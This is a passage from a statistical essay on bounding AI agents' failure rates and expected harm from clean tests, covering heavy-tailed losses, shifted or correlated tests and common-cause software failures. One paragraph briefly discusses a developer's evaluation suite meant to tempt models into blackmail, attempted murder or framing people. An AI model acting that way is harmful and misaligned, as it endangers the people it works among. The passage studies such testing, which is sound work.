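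The agreement is reassuring, but Rahrouh's results also show how much the prior matters. With a prior equivalent to one imaginary failure, the chance of completing five more tasks without failure after 20 clean tests is 80%. A prior of two imaginary failures lowers it to 65%, and a prior of a hundredth of a failure raises it to 99.8%. Rahrouh notes that a suitable prior can make any number of tests look sufficient. Coolen's range avoids the choice of prior, but it still relies on the assumption that future tasks resemble the tests.

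In all of these versions, getting the chance of failure down to 1% takes 99 clean tests per future use, about a third of the number the confidence bound requires. The confidence bound is stricter because it uses the highest failure rate that the tests have not ruled out.

### Losses that average out

Suppose that the agent's true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and that each failure costs its owner a $1,000 refund. Over 10 million independent tasks, the owner should expect about 10,000 failures, with a 95% chance of between 9,800 and 10,200. The bill would be $10 million, give or take 2%, and an insurer could cover it for a dollar a task plus a margin. A failure rate is the right thing to measure for losses like these, because the owner can forecast the total without knowing which tasks will fail, and the percentage error in the forecast shrinks the longer the agent runs.

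Now suppose that the failure is irreversible and that the agent's true rate is far lower, at 1 in 100 million. The expected number of failures over the deployment is 0.1, which means about a 90% chance that nothing happens and a 10% chance that the owner loses everything. If the disaster comes on the second day, there are no later tasks to offset the loss.

Insurance can sometimes restore the averaging by pooling many owners. An insurer covering 1,000 owners would expect about 95 to suffer a disaster and could set its premiums accordingly. But this works only if money can make up for the loss and the agents do not all fail at once. Money cannot bring back people who have died, and if the loss falls on everybody, nobody outside the pool is left to pay.

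Rahrouh applies this distinction in the thesis by calculating the probability of a period without any failure when a failure would end the operation, and the expected number of failures or their total cost when the operation can survive them.

The two measures can lead to different choices. One of Rahrouh's examples compares a system that will certainly face five tasks with one that has a 90% chance of facing none and a 10% chance of facing fifty. Both face five tasks on average, so after equally long clean tests they have the same expected number of failures. But a 95% chance of avoiding failure altogether takes 95 clean tests for the first system and only 50 for the second. The second needs fewer because its failures are concentrated in the busy scenario, where several may occur together, and a disaster that ends the operation can happen only once. An owner who pays for each failure should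 treat the two systems alike, but one who cannot survive any failure should prefer the second.

### The case for keeping a number

Probability still matters in decisions about a single catastrophe. Someone who must choose an agent for one irreversible job should prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster to a 1 in 10 chance, even though the job will never be repeated. Almost every useful activity carries some chance of disaster, and judging a risk tolerable requires some idea of its size.

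Littlewood and Strigini take this view of software. They argue that it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers quantify other risks, and that developers should have to demonstrate that they have met the requirement. They consider the objection that a requirement too strict to verify does more to prepare for future lawsuits than to protect users. They reply that such requirements usually come from a risk assessment of the whole plant or aircraft. If nobody can show that the computer meets its share, nobody can show that the whole meets its target, even if the computer's requirement is removed.

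On this view, "fewer than 1 in 1,000" is the wrong limit because it applies to one task, and the owner is deciding about 10 million. The remedy is to set a limit on the chance of disaster across all the tasks and work backwards to a rate per task. An owner who will accept a 1% chance of disaster over 10 million tasks needs an agent that fails on no more than about one task in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini's fleet calculation works in the other direction, from a rate to a total. If each of the 1,000 aircraft flies about nine hours a day, the fleet flies roughly 100 million hours in 30 years. At the target rate of one failure in a billion hours, the expected number of failures is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is just under 10%. Regulators and passengers can debate the target in this form.

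The answer also depends on which failures and whose use are counted. The 10% is for one type of failure. If the aircraft have 100 such types, each would have to be a hundred times rarer, at one in 100 billion hours, to keep the overall chance at 10%. Similarly, if 1,000 owners of AI agents each accept a 1% chance of disaster, each may be acting sensibly, but together they should expect about ten disasters.

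The FAA partly addresses this by defining an "extremely improbable" condition as one that nobody anticipates over the life of the whole fleet. A manufacturer applying for approval has to make its case for every airplane that the approval will cover. But the numerical guideline is one in a billion per flight hour, regardless of the fleet's size. If 10,000 airplanes of one type flew 100,000 hours each, they would accumulate a billion hours. A condition exactly at the guideline would then have a 63% chance of occurring at least once, which is hard to reconcile with the FAA's definition.

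The claim should state the risk over the whole exposure, but it still needs evidence. To show by testing alone, at 95% confidence, that the fleet's chance of a failure is below 10%, engineers would need about 28 failure-free test hours for every hour the fleet will ever fly. Littlewood and Strigini accept this difficulty. They argue for numerical requirements, but in the same article they also argue that nobody can currently verify the strictest ones.

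### Bounding an event and excluding it

A bound limits how probable an event is, while an exclusion is a claim that the event cannot happen, or cannot happen in a particular way. If a test shows that an agent rarely makes unauthorised payments, it bounds the risk that those payments will empty a bank account. Giving the agent no access to the account excludes unauthorised payments by the agent as long as the access control works, however often the agent makes mistakes.

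The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the regulation that the agency's numerical guidance supports, requires that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and that it not result from a single failure.

The second requirement excludes one route to a crash, but two parts can still fail on the same flight and cause one. For some of these combinations, the regulation again sets a numerical limit. When two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show, among other things, that the combined probability of the hidden failures does not exceed 1 in 1,000.

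Exclusions also depend on judgement, which can be wrong. The FAA can accept that a single failure is extremely improbable if it is so physically implausible that the agency does not expect it ever to happen.

### When the bound is true and the catastrophe happens

Suppose the agent completes 499,999 real tasks safely and then causes an irreversible disaster on the next one. The claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 is now much better supported than before, because one failure in 500,000 tasks gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 105,000. This bound is about a hundred times tighter than the one from the original test, even though the disaster that the test was meant to guard against has happened.

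A failure rate below 1 in 1,000 still allows for a disaster during the deployment, so the disaster does not contradict the bound. An owner who took the bound as a promise that there would be none was mistaken, as was anyone who claimed that such a failure was impossible.

The philosopher Charles Peirce took this point further in *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903), saying that an event with a probability of zero could still occur millions of times. If probability means frequency in an endless run of trials, any finite number of occurrences leaves it unchanged. In that sense, even a failure rate of exactly zero would not rule out a failure.

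A single failure can still be strong evidence against a bound, depending on when it happens. Suppose the aircraft fleet's rate of catastrophic failure is either one in a billion flight hours or one in 10 million. If the first failure comes after only a million hours, it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about 90. Investigators would have good reason to doubt the original claim, although a system that met its target could also fail that early. If the first failure comes after 100 million hours, the long clean record outweighs it, and the evidence favours the lower rate by about 200 to 1, even if the crash is just as bad.

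How the accident happened can matter more than either calculation. If the manufacturer had argued that no single failure could bring down the airplane, and a single failure did, that argument was wrong. Any estimate that relied on it needs redoing, even if the number of accidents is still within the bound.

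## Bounding expected harm when losses are heavy-tailed

A clean test can also put an upper bound on the expected harm per use, provided the harm from any one failure is limited.

Suppose that no failure can cost more than an amount *B*, and that a certain kind of failure never occurs in *n* independent trials. By the rule of three, its probability is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Even if every such failure cost the full *B*, this kind of failure would add less than the following amount to the expected harm per use:

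3*B*/*n*

With losses capped at $1 billion and a million clean trials, the limit on expected harm is $3,000 per use. Testers do not have to specify the failure beforehand. The probability of a loss larger than the largest one in the sample is also below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so the $3,000 limit applies to the expected harm from all losses worse than any the testers have seen.

The test supplies only the "3 in a million". The cap does the rest:

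| Largest possible loss | Limit on unseen expected harm per use after a million clean trials |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3 cents |
| $1 million | $3 |
| $1 billion | $3,000 |
| $1 trillion | $3 million |

All four rows use the same test results. Raising the assumed worst case from $1 billion to $1 trillion raises the limit a thousandfold, and the million trials cannot show which assumption is right. The limit combines the highest failure rate that the test has not ruled out with the worst possible loss, so it is not a forecast. But lowering the limit for a $1 billion worst case from $3,000 to $1 by testing alone would take 3 billion clean trials.

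When trials also produce ordinary losses of many sizes, statisticians need a method that bounds the average of all losses. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, review the options for programs that estimate a system's properties by simulating it at random. They recommend a method that finds the highest average loss consistent with both the sample and the cap, by moving a small share of the results up to the cap. For a million trials at 95% confidence, that share is about 0.14%. With a $1 billion cap, this can add $1.4 million per use to the bound, about 450 times the amount the rule of three gives. The rule of three gives a tighter bound here because it uses the fact that no large loss occurred.

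### Without a cap

In 1956 Raghu Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved that no useful upper limit on an average exists without some such restriction. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) lists the theorem's conditions: every allowed distribution has a finite mean, the mean could be any number, and a mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed. Chen applies the result to averages of nonnegative quantities, such as losses.

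The proof uses two hypothetical systems, A and B. System A has modest losses. System B behaves exactly like A, except that on a tiny fraction *ε* of uses it causes an enormous loss *L*, which adds about *εL* to its average loss. The probability that *L* does not occur in *n* trials of B is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, and in that case the results look exactly like results from A.

Let *n* be a million and *ε* one in a billion. The testers miss the enormous loss 99.9% of the time, whatever its size. If the loss is $1 trillion, B's average loss per use is $1,000 higher than A's, and if it is $1 quadrillion, the difference is $1 million.

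Suppose a procedure turns test results into an upper limit on the average loss, and the limit is correct at least 95% of the time for every possible system. To be correct that often for B, the procedure must give a limit above $1 million nearly 95% of the time on results like A's. The same argument works for any other amount and any smaller *ε*, so the procedure must give A an infinite limit at least 95% of the time, even if A never causes a loss. A longer test does not help, because for any *n*, *ε* can be small enough that the sample will probably miss B's rare large loss.

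*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) restates the theorem in terms of tests. If a test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim about the mean, whatever the distribution, then it also has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a false one, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time without using the data.

Textbook confidence intervals for an average need no cap on losses, but they rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of a large enough sample approximately follows a bell curve if the variance is finite. The sample size required depends on the distribution, which the tester does not know. Budde and colleagues tried the textbook interval on a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a very large outcome, using 500 simulated runs. The nominal 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, which is also the chance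 that 500 runs include the large outcome at least once. When the runs do not include it, the interval shrinks to a narrow range around the wrong value.

This mistake is common. Only two of the simulation tools that Budde and colleagues surveyed used a valid method for averages, and only when the model had an obvious cap.

### Lower limits survive

Events that the testers did not see can only add to the expected loss, because no loss is negative. A sample can therefore still give a lower bound on the expected loss.

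The simplest way to put a lower bound on the true average loss is to use Markov's inequality, which implies that a sample average of non-negative quantities has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being 20 or more times the true average. If the testers observe an average loss of $200 per use, they can say with 95% confidence that the true average is at least $10. This method works for any distribution of non-negative losses and any sample size.

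Better methods give higher limits. Budde and colleagues set the largest losses in the sample to zero, about 1,360 of them in a million trials, and average what is left. They prove that this limit approaches the true average as the sample grows, provided the true average is finite. Zhu and Duchi extend the Clopper-Pearson method from counts of failures to any non-negative amounts, also without assuming anything about the largest possible value.

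These methods give a lower limit on an average, which is more useful to sellers than to safety engineers. A company can use them to show that its average revenue per customer exceeds a target, however irregular the revenue is. A tester can use them to show that an agent's expected harm is too high for deployment. Showing that the expected harm is low enough requires an upper limit, which these methods don't provide. If a test records no harm, the lower limit is zero.

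### Assumptions that restore an upper limit

A cap on losses is the most direct way around the theorem. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, instead allow uncapped losses whose variance is below a known number. They stress that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. If the variance is infinite, the statistician must know a limit on a weaker measure of spread.

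If the standard deviation σ is known, Chebyshev's inequality puts the true average within σ/√(0.05*n*) of the sample average, with 95% confidence. For a million trials and a standard deviation of $1 million, the margin is about $4,500. That is close to the $3,000 from the billion-dollar cap, but this method requires no cap.

But it is hard to see how anyone could know the standard deviation without already knowing about the catastrophes. By the same inequality, a standard deviation of $1 million implies that losses $1 billion above the average occur in at most one use in a million, which is the sort of claim the test was supposed to establish. The sample standard deviation is no substitute, because it leaves out the same rare losses as the sample average.

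Some estimators are less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary average, but they still require an assumption about σ, the standard deviation of the losses. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) describes the median-of-means, which divides the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. A single extreme loss can then distort only one block's average. The advantage appears at very high confidence. With a million trials and a permitted failure probability of one in a million, Chebyshev's margin for the ordinary average is σ, while the margin for the median-of-means is about σ/48. If the test produces no losses, every block averages zero, so the estimate is also zero and the margin depends entirely on the assumed σ.

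Heavier tails also mean that each additional trial reduces the error less. When the variance is finite, halving the error takes four times as many trials. Lugosi and Mendelson give the corresponding rate when the variance is infinite but the average of the deviations raised to some power below two is finite. Halving the error takes eight times as many trials if that power is 1.5, and about 2 million times as many if it is 1.05. They also prove that no estimator can improve on these rates in general.

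A third option is to assume a shape for the tail. If losses follow a known curve, we can use the frequent small losses to work out how often large ones occur. Forecasters of extreme events reason this way. It only works if the curve holds far beyond the largest loss in the data, where there are no observations to test it.

### How many of the trials count

Between a known variance and no assumption at all there is a range of intermediate cases, which Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, grade by difficulty. Their grade, α, lies between 0 and 1. It is roughly the share of the variance that comes from outcomes moderate enough for a sample of *n* to reveal. They call the product *n*α the "effective sample size", because the best possible confidence interval has a width proportional to

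σ / √(*n*α)

If α is 0.01, for example, the interval is ten times as wide as it would be if α were 1.

The reduction can be extreme for rare catastrophes. Suppose an agent's ordinary losses have a standard deviation of $1,000, and each use also carries a 1 in 10 million chance of a $1 billion loss. The rare loss adds $100 per use to the expected harm and accounts for about 99.999% of the variance, but a million trials will usually not include one. α, as Hammouda and colleagues define it, is then about 1 in 100,000, so the million trials count as about ten. Without the rare loss, nearly all of the million would count if the ordinary losses were well behaved.

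There is a 90% chance that a million trials of either agent contain no billion-dollar loss, so the tester probably can't tell which of the two is being tested. Hammouda and colleagues prove that this problem is general. An interval that is valid for hard cases has to be as wide as those cases require, even when the data come from an easy one. No procedure can safely narrow the interval by inferring from the sample that the case is easy, so a lower limit on α has to come from outside the data.

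Their proof refines the one with systems A and B. Both distributions are mostly the same bell curve, plus a small component that lies far from the curve in one and close to it in the other. For a sample of 200, they set this component at about 1.5% of the population. Such a sample contains three observations from the component on average, but about 5% of the time it contains none, which is enough to break a 95% guarantee.

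In simulations, Hammouda and colleagues compared their interval with the textbook one at α values of 1, 0.25 and 0.1. The textbook interval missed the true average more often as α fell. Their interval, calculated throughout on the assumption that α was at least 0.25, was wider but kept its stated coverage. It did so even at 0.1, where the assumption was false, but the theory does not guarantee this in general.

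### A sample average that looks stable

All this would be easier to live with if a dangerous tail made the data look erratic. Often it does not, as a Pareto distribution shows. In this common model of heavy-tailed losses, the chance of exceeding an amount falls as a power of that amount. Suppose that every incident involving an agent costs at least $1,000, and that the chance of one costing more than *x* dollars is

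(1,000/*x*)^1.05

The median incident costs about $1,900, and the true average is $21,000. An owner who keeps a running average would typically see something like this:

| Incidents recorded | Typical sample average |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | $7,400 |
| 3,000 | $7,900 |
| 6,000 | $8,300 |
| 1 million | $11,000 |

Between 1,500 and 6,000 incidents, the typical average (the median over many repetitions of the same exercise) rises by only 12%. It is still well under half the true figure, though most owners would conclude that it had settled. About two-thirds of the expected loss comes from incidents costing more than $2.9 million, and half of all samples of 3,000 contain no incident that large. The owner would need on the order of 10²⁰ incidents for the typical average to come within 10% of the true figure.

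The sample average settles slowly because the tail exponent, 1.05, is barely above 1. At an exponent of 3, it would settle quickly. At 1 or below, the true average is infinite, so the sample average never settles.

Heavy-tailed losses can also arise from thin-tailed growth rates, so a researcher who studies only growth rates would miss them. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb points out that deaths in an epidemic can have an infinite mean even if the epidemic's growth rate has a thin tail, because growth compounds. If growth rates vary between outbreaks according to an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, outbreak sizes after any fixed time follow a Pareto distribution. The Pareto exponent falls as the outbreaks go on, so a longer period of growth makes the tail heavier.

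### Deaths in epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), by Cirillo and Taleb, is the best-known attempt to measure such a tail for real catastrophes. They collected estimates of the deaths in 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020, each of which killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone accounts for nearly 40% of all the deaths.

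If the mean were finite, the largest event's share of the total should shrink towards zero as the list grows. Cirillo and Taleb found no such decline. For the epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, roughly a third of the list, they estimated a Pareto exponent of about 0.62, which implies an infinite mean. They report that war deaths behave similarly.

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the mean death toll cannot be infinite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore set a cap at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion. They stretched the scale so that the cap moved to infinity, fitted the tail on that scale and converted the result back. The average for the large epidemics rose from 13.9 million deaths in the raw data to 20.1 million, and the average for all epidemics rose from 4.9 million to 7 million. On their analysis, the historical average understates expected deaths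 by almost a third.

They tested the estimate 10,000 times with every death toll randomly altered by up to 20%, and another 10,000 times with up to seven epidemics deleted. The exponent always implied an infinite mean. They concede that the exponent's standard error is large enough that more data could change this conclusion.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same list and disputed both the data and the curve. The list has only one epidemic between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years since 2000. Corral attributes this to missing records, and points out that deleting events at random cannot correct for events that never made the list. (The main results hardly changed when Corral used only the more complete period from 1485 to 2000, which excludes the Black Death.)

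The objection to the curve matters more for expected harm. Corral fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. This distribution has a heavy tail but a finite mean. Simulated samples of 72 log-normal epidemics looked just like the historical data on every check Cirillo and Taleb had used, including the persistently large share of the largest event. In the shorter *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, also from 2020, Corral found that a Pareto tail describes the data as well as a log-normal one only for the 21 deadliest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. Below that, the log-normal fits significantly better.

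The log-normal curve that Corral fitted has a finite mean of about 26 million deaths per epidemic, more than five times the historical average. About 57% of this mean comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. If no epidemic can exceed 7.7 billion deaths, the mean falls to about 14 million, which is still twice Cirillo and Taleb's figure. Twenty-five centuries of records therefore cannot determine the average toll even to within a factor of two. Corral seems to be right that the data do not establish an infinite mean, but the log-normal curve implies more expected harm than Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, even though it looks milder.

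### Averaging only the worst cases

Risk managers often replace the overall average with measures of the tail. Value-at-risk is the threshold at which the worst few percent of outcomes begin, and conditional value-at-risk, also called expected shortfall, is the mean of those outcomes. Conditional value-at-risk may seem better suited to catastrophes because it focuses on extreme losses.

Bahadur and Savage's theorem also applies to conditional value-at-risk, here the mean of the worst 5% of losses. That mean is never lower than the overall mean, so an upper limit on it would also be an upper limit on the overall mean, which they showed does not exist. The problem is worse for conditional value-at-risk, because an unseen loss that adds $3,000 to the overall mean can add as much as $60,000 to the mean of the worst 5%, where it is spread over a twentieth as many outcomes. Algorithms that keep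 conditional value-at-risk below a target therefore also need a cap on losses or something equivalent.

The threshold is much easier to estimate than the mean loss beyond it. In the Pareto example, the worst 5% of incidents begin at about $17,000, and an estimate from a sample of 3,000 would typically fall between $15,000 and $20,000, with no assumption about the tail. The mean of the worst 5% is about $364,000, but an estimate from the same sample would typically be around $100,000.

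Testers can therefore bound how often losses exceed any given amount. The method that Budde and colleagues recommend gives bounds for all amounts at once, and the rule of three gives a tighter bound for amounts that no trial reached. For example, if no loss exceeded $10 million in a million trials, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3 uses in a million will exceed it. This may be enough for some owners. An owner who would be bankrupt at $10 million has no financial reason to distinguish larger losses and can treat $10 million as the cap, which limits the unseen expected loss to $30 per use.

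### The reply that every real loss has a limit

A practical objection is that infinite averages and quadrillion-dollar losses are mathematical inventions. An agent cannot lose more money than exists or kill more people than are alive, so losses always have a cap. On this view, the theorem never strictly applies, and the bound 3*B*/*n* is always available.

Capping the possible loss gives a valid upper limit on expected harm after any number of clean trials, but the limit can stay too high to be useful until that number is very large. For a system that might conceivably cause a global catastrophe, the cap could be the world population. After a million clean trials, the upper limit on expected deaths would then be about 23,000 per use. To lower it to one expected death over 10 million uses, testers would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ clean trials.

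A remote cap alone does little to bound expected harm, as the epidemic data show. With 72 epidemics and a cap of 7.7 billion deaths, the possibility of an epidemic worse than the Black Death could add more than 300 million expected deaths per epidemic. Cirillo and Taleb's figure of 7 million is far lower because they also assumed a shape for the tail. They note that capped and uncapped tails are indistinguishable in practically any sample because they differ only close to the cap. Corral likewise calculated that allowing for the cap changes even the Black Death's figure by less than 1%, which makes no practical difference to the fit.

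If the bank caps the agent's payments at $10,000 per task, a million clean trials limit the unseen expected loss from payments to 3 cents per task. Lowering the cap tenfold reduces this figure as much as running ten times as many trials, and usually costs far less. But the owner has to check that the cap covers every way the agent can do damage. A payment cap doesn't stop the agent from deleting a customer's records or publishing them.

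The cap also has to apply to the people whose losses are being counted. An insurer can limit its payout to the sum insured, and a company can lose no more than it owns, so an insurer or shareholder can reasonably use these limits in the formula. A regulator calculating the harm to everyone cannot use them, because customers, neighbours or taxpayers bear the rest of the loss.

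## When tests are not independent samples of real use

The agent's bound of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the 3,000 test tasks are independent draws from the operational profile. The tasks come from the wrong distribution if real use differs from the tests, and they are not independent if they resemble each other or if several systems can fail for the same reason. Some of these problems only loosen the bound by a factor that a tester can calculate, but others leave it unrelated to the failure rate in real use.

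### When real use differs from the tests

Suppose 1% of the agent's test tasks involved payments, but 20% of its real tasks do. Then only 30 of the 3,000 tests involved payments, and 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 10% on payments. Since payments are a fifth of the real work, the agent's overall failure rate could be 2%, which is twenty times the original bound.

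The general rule comes from writing out the two rates. Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that the agent fails on input *x*. Its failure rate in testing is the average of *f*(*x*), weighted by how often each input comes up in the tests. Its failure rate in use is the same average, weighted by how often each input comes up in use. If no input is more than *w* times likelier in use than in testing, each term in the second average is at most *w* times the matching term in the first, so the whole average is too. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in use is therefore

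3*w*/*n*

In the payments example, *w* is 20. The correction can also lower the bound. If serious failures can happen only on payments, *w* only has to cover payments. Making payments 60% of the tests gives a *w* of one third and a bound of 1 in 3,000.

For an input that never appears in the tests, no *w* is large enough. The tests contain no information about such inputs, so the agent might fail on all of them. If they make up a share *u* of real use, the tester has to add the whole share:

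3*w*/*n* + *u*

If 0.5% of real tasks arrive in a language that no test used, the upper bound on the failure rate cannot fall below 0.5%, however many tests the developer runs in other languages.

Testers can estimate *w* and *u* by sampling real tasks, without knowing whether the agent succeeded on them. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen real tasks and all belong to kinds they have tested, the untested share *u* is below 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three. With *w* equal to 1, the bound on the total failure rate is then 1 in 500. The confidence is at least 90%, because the bound from the original test and the bound on *u* each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong. For a target of one in a billion, checking the untested share takes 3 billion real tasks, at least as many as the original test needs.

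The weak point is deciding what counts as a tested kind. Two payments can look alike to the tester and differ in the one detail that makes the agent fail, much as the Ariane 5 rocket's flight looked to its engineers like a job for software that had worked on Ariane 4. A sample of last month's tasks also can't include whatever customers start asking for next month. (Conformal methods in machine learning assume exchangeability rather than i.i.d. data, and a change in conditions breaks that too.)

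### Ten thousand variations on a hundred scenarios

Developers often turn a small test into a large one by varying names, amounts and wording. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios, generates 100 variations of each and sees no failures. Treating the results as 10,000 independent trials gives a bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate.

But if the agent's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the second variation adds little to the first. Call a scenario "bad" if the agent fails on at least some variations of it. The result then depends on how often the agent fails within a bad scenario:

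| Share of variations that fail in a bad scenario | 95% upper bound on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% |

In the top row, the 10,000 tests provide exactly as much evidence as 100 independent tests, because one variation would have exposed a bad scenario as surely as a hundred. In the bottom row, they provide nearly as much as 10,000 independent tests. A developer who has seen no failures can't tell which row applies, because only failures would show whether they cluster. The safe choice is to count scenarios as trials and report a bound of 3%. Lowering the bound requires more scenarios, which are harder to write than variations.

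Some safety tests contain very few independent samples. The system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), describes a suite meant to tempt models into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The suite consists of many similar variants of three core scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, three trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. Even that bound assumes that Anthropic drew the scenarios at random from the situations the model will meet, but they were deliberately exotic. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from the suite, partly because it did not trust the suite to represent real extreme situations.

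### When clean tests lower confidence

Real failures often cluster in time as well. A self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row when the weather suddenly changes, and a program may keep failing after an error corrupts its memory, until someone restarts it.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculated what such clustering does to a reliability claim. Their model has two unknowns: the overall failure rate *x*, and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals *x*, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is

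(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

With independent trials, a system that fails 10% of the time has almost no chance of passing all of 1,000 trials. At the other extreme, where λ is 1, every trial has the same outcome as the first, so the same system has a 90% chance of passing them all, however many there are.

Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who has some confidence beforehand that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 100,000, and then sees 100,000 tests without a failure. They use conservative Bayesian inference, choosing the least favourable prior that fits what the assessor is willing to state. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor gives even a 0.35% probability to positive correlation between tests, the bound rises to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher.

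The jump is so large because more testing cannot remove the doubt about correlated failures. A clean run soon rules out a bad system whose trials are independent, but a bad system whose results are perfectly correlated is as likely to pass a long test as a short one. A good system becomes less likely to pass as the test gets longer. If it fails on average once in 100,000 tests, it has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 in a row. As the clean run grows, confidence in the system therefore first rises and then falls towards zero.

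This has a practical interpretation. After enough clean tests, there is reason to suspect the tests themselves, because the inputs may all be easy or the program that checks the answers may be broken. A few failures can help by showing that the checker works and that the tests don't all have to produce the same outcome. Confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of clean tests required.

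Wrongly assuming independence matters much less when the system might be perfect, as simple software might be. In that case, more tests without failures never lower confidence, although confidence levels off below 100%. The extreme results also depend on assuming that correlation could be literally perfect, and an assessor can gather other evidence against that, for example by planting known failures to see whether the checker notices them. Salako and Zhao recommend judging the effect case by case. A 0.35% doubt about independence seems small for an AI agent, whose tests often come from one generator and whose grader is often another AI model.

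### Programs written apart that fail together

Engineers use backups to build a very reliable system from moderately reliable parts, and the calculated reliability depends on the parts failing independently. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that do the same job and vote on each answer. If each program fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

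Hardware components can fail almost independently if engineers give each one its own case and power supply. Software is more prone to common-cause failure, in which several components fail together for the same reason, because programmers working separately may make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson tested this in a well-known experiment, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write their own version of the same program without consulting each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those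 of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine both failed on 325 inputs, while their separate failure rates predict about two if failures were independent.

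Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but gives wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer left out the second case. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

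*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that voting still helped. The average failure rate for three programs voting together was 0.004%, about 17 times lower than for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply an improvement of more than 600 times.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written independently can fail together. They define the difficulty of an input as the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. On a given input, two randomly chosen programs both fail with a probability equal to the difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives

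P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is what the joint failure rate would be if failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty raises the joint failure rate above the first term.

Suppose independently written programs fail on an average of 1 input in 1,000. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs both fail on 1 input in a million. If instead a tenth of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest, the average is still 1 in 1,000, but two programs both fail on 1 input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. On inputs where more than half of all programs fail, adding more programs to a majority vote makes the system worse, because the majority is usually wrong.

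Debugging may help less than it seems to. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the multi-version method, and three of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They objected that Knight and Leveson had used a casual classroom process and too few acceptance tests. They also thought the task was too small to allow real diversity, because its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They said the UCLA experiment had found few identical faults.

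In their reply, Knight and Leveson point out that the UCLA team counted identical faults and never tested whether failures were independent, even though different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also argue that the longer specification reduced diversity because it told programmers which algorithms to use. Their own programs failed less often than those in any of the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. All of these experiments used students.

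The best support for the result comes from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which a NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

The critics were right that one small program is a narrow basis for judging a whole method, as Knight and Leveson had said in the original paper. But Knight and Leveson claimed only that engineers cannot simply assume independence, and one good counterexample is enough to show that.

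Experiments cannot settle whether very reliable programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test would still have about a 92% chance of producing no joint failures. An engineer who saw none might take that as evidence of independence and claim a joint failure rate a thousand times too low.

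### Copies of one model

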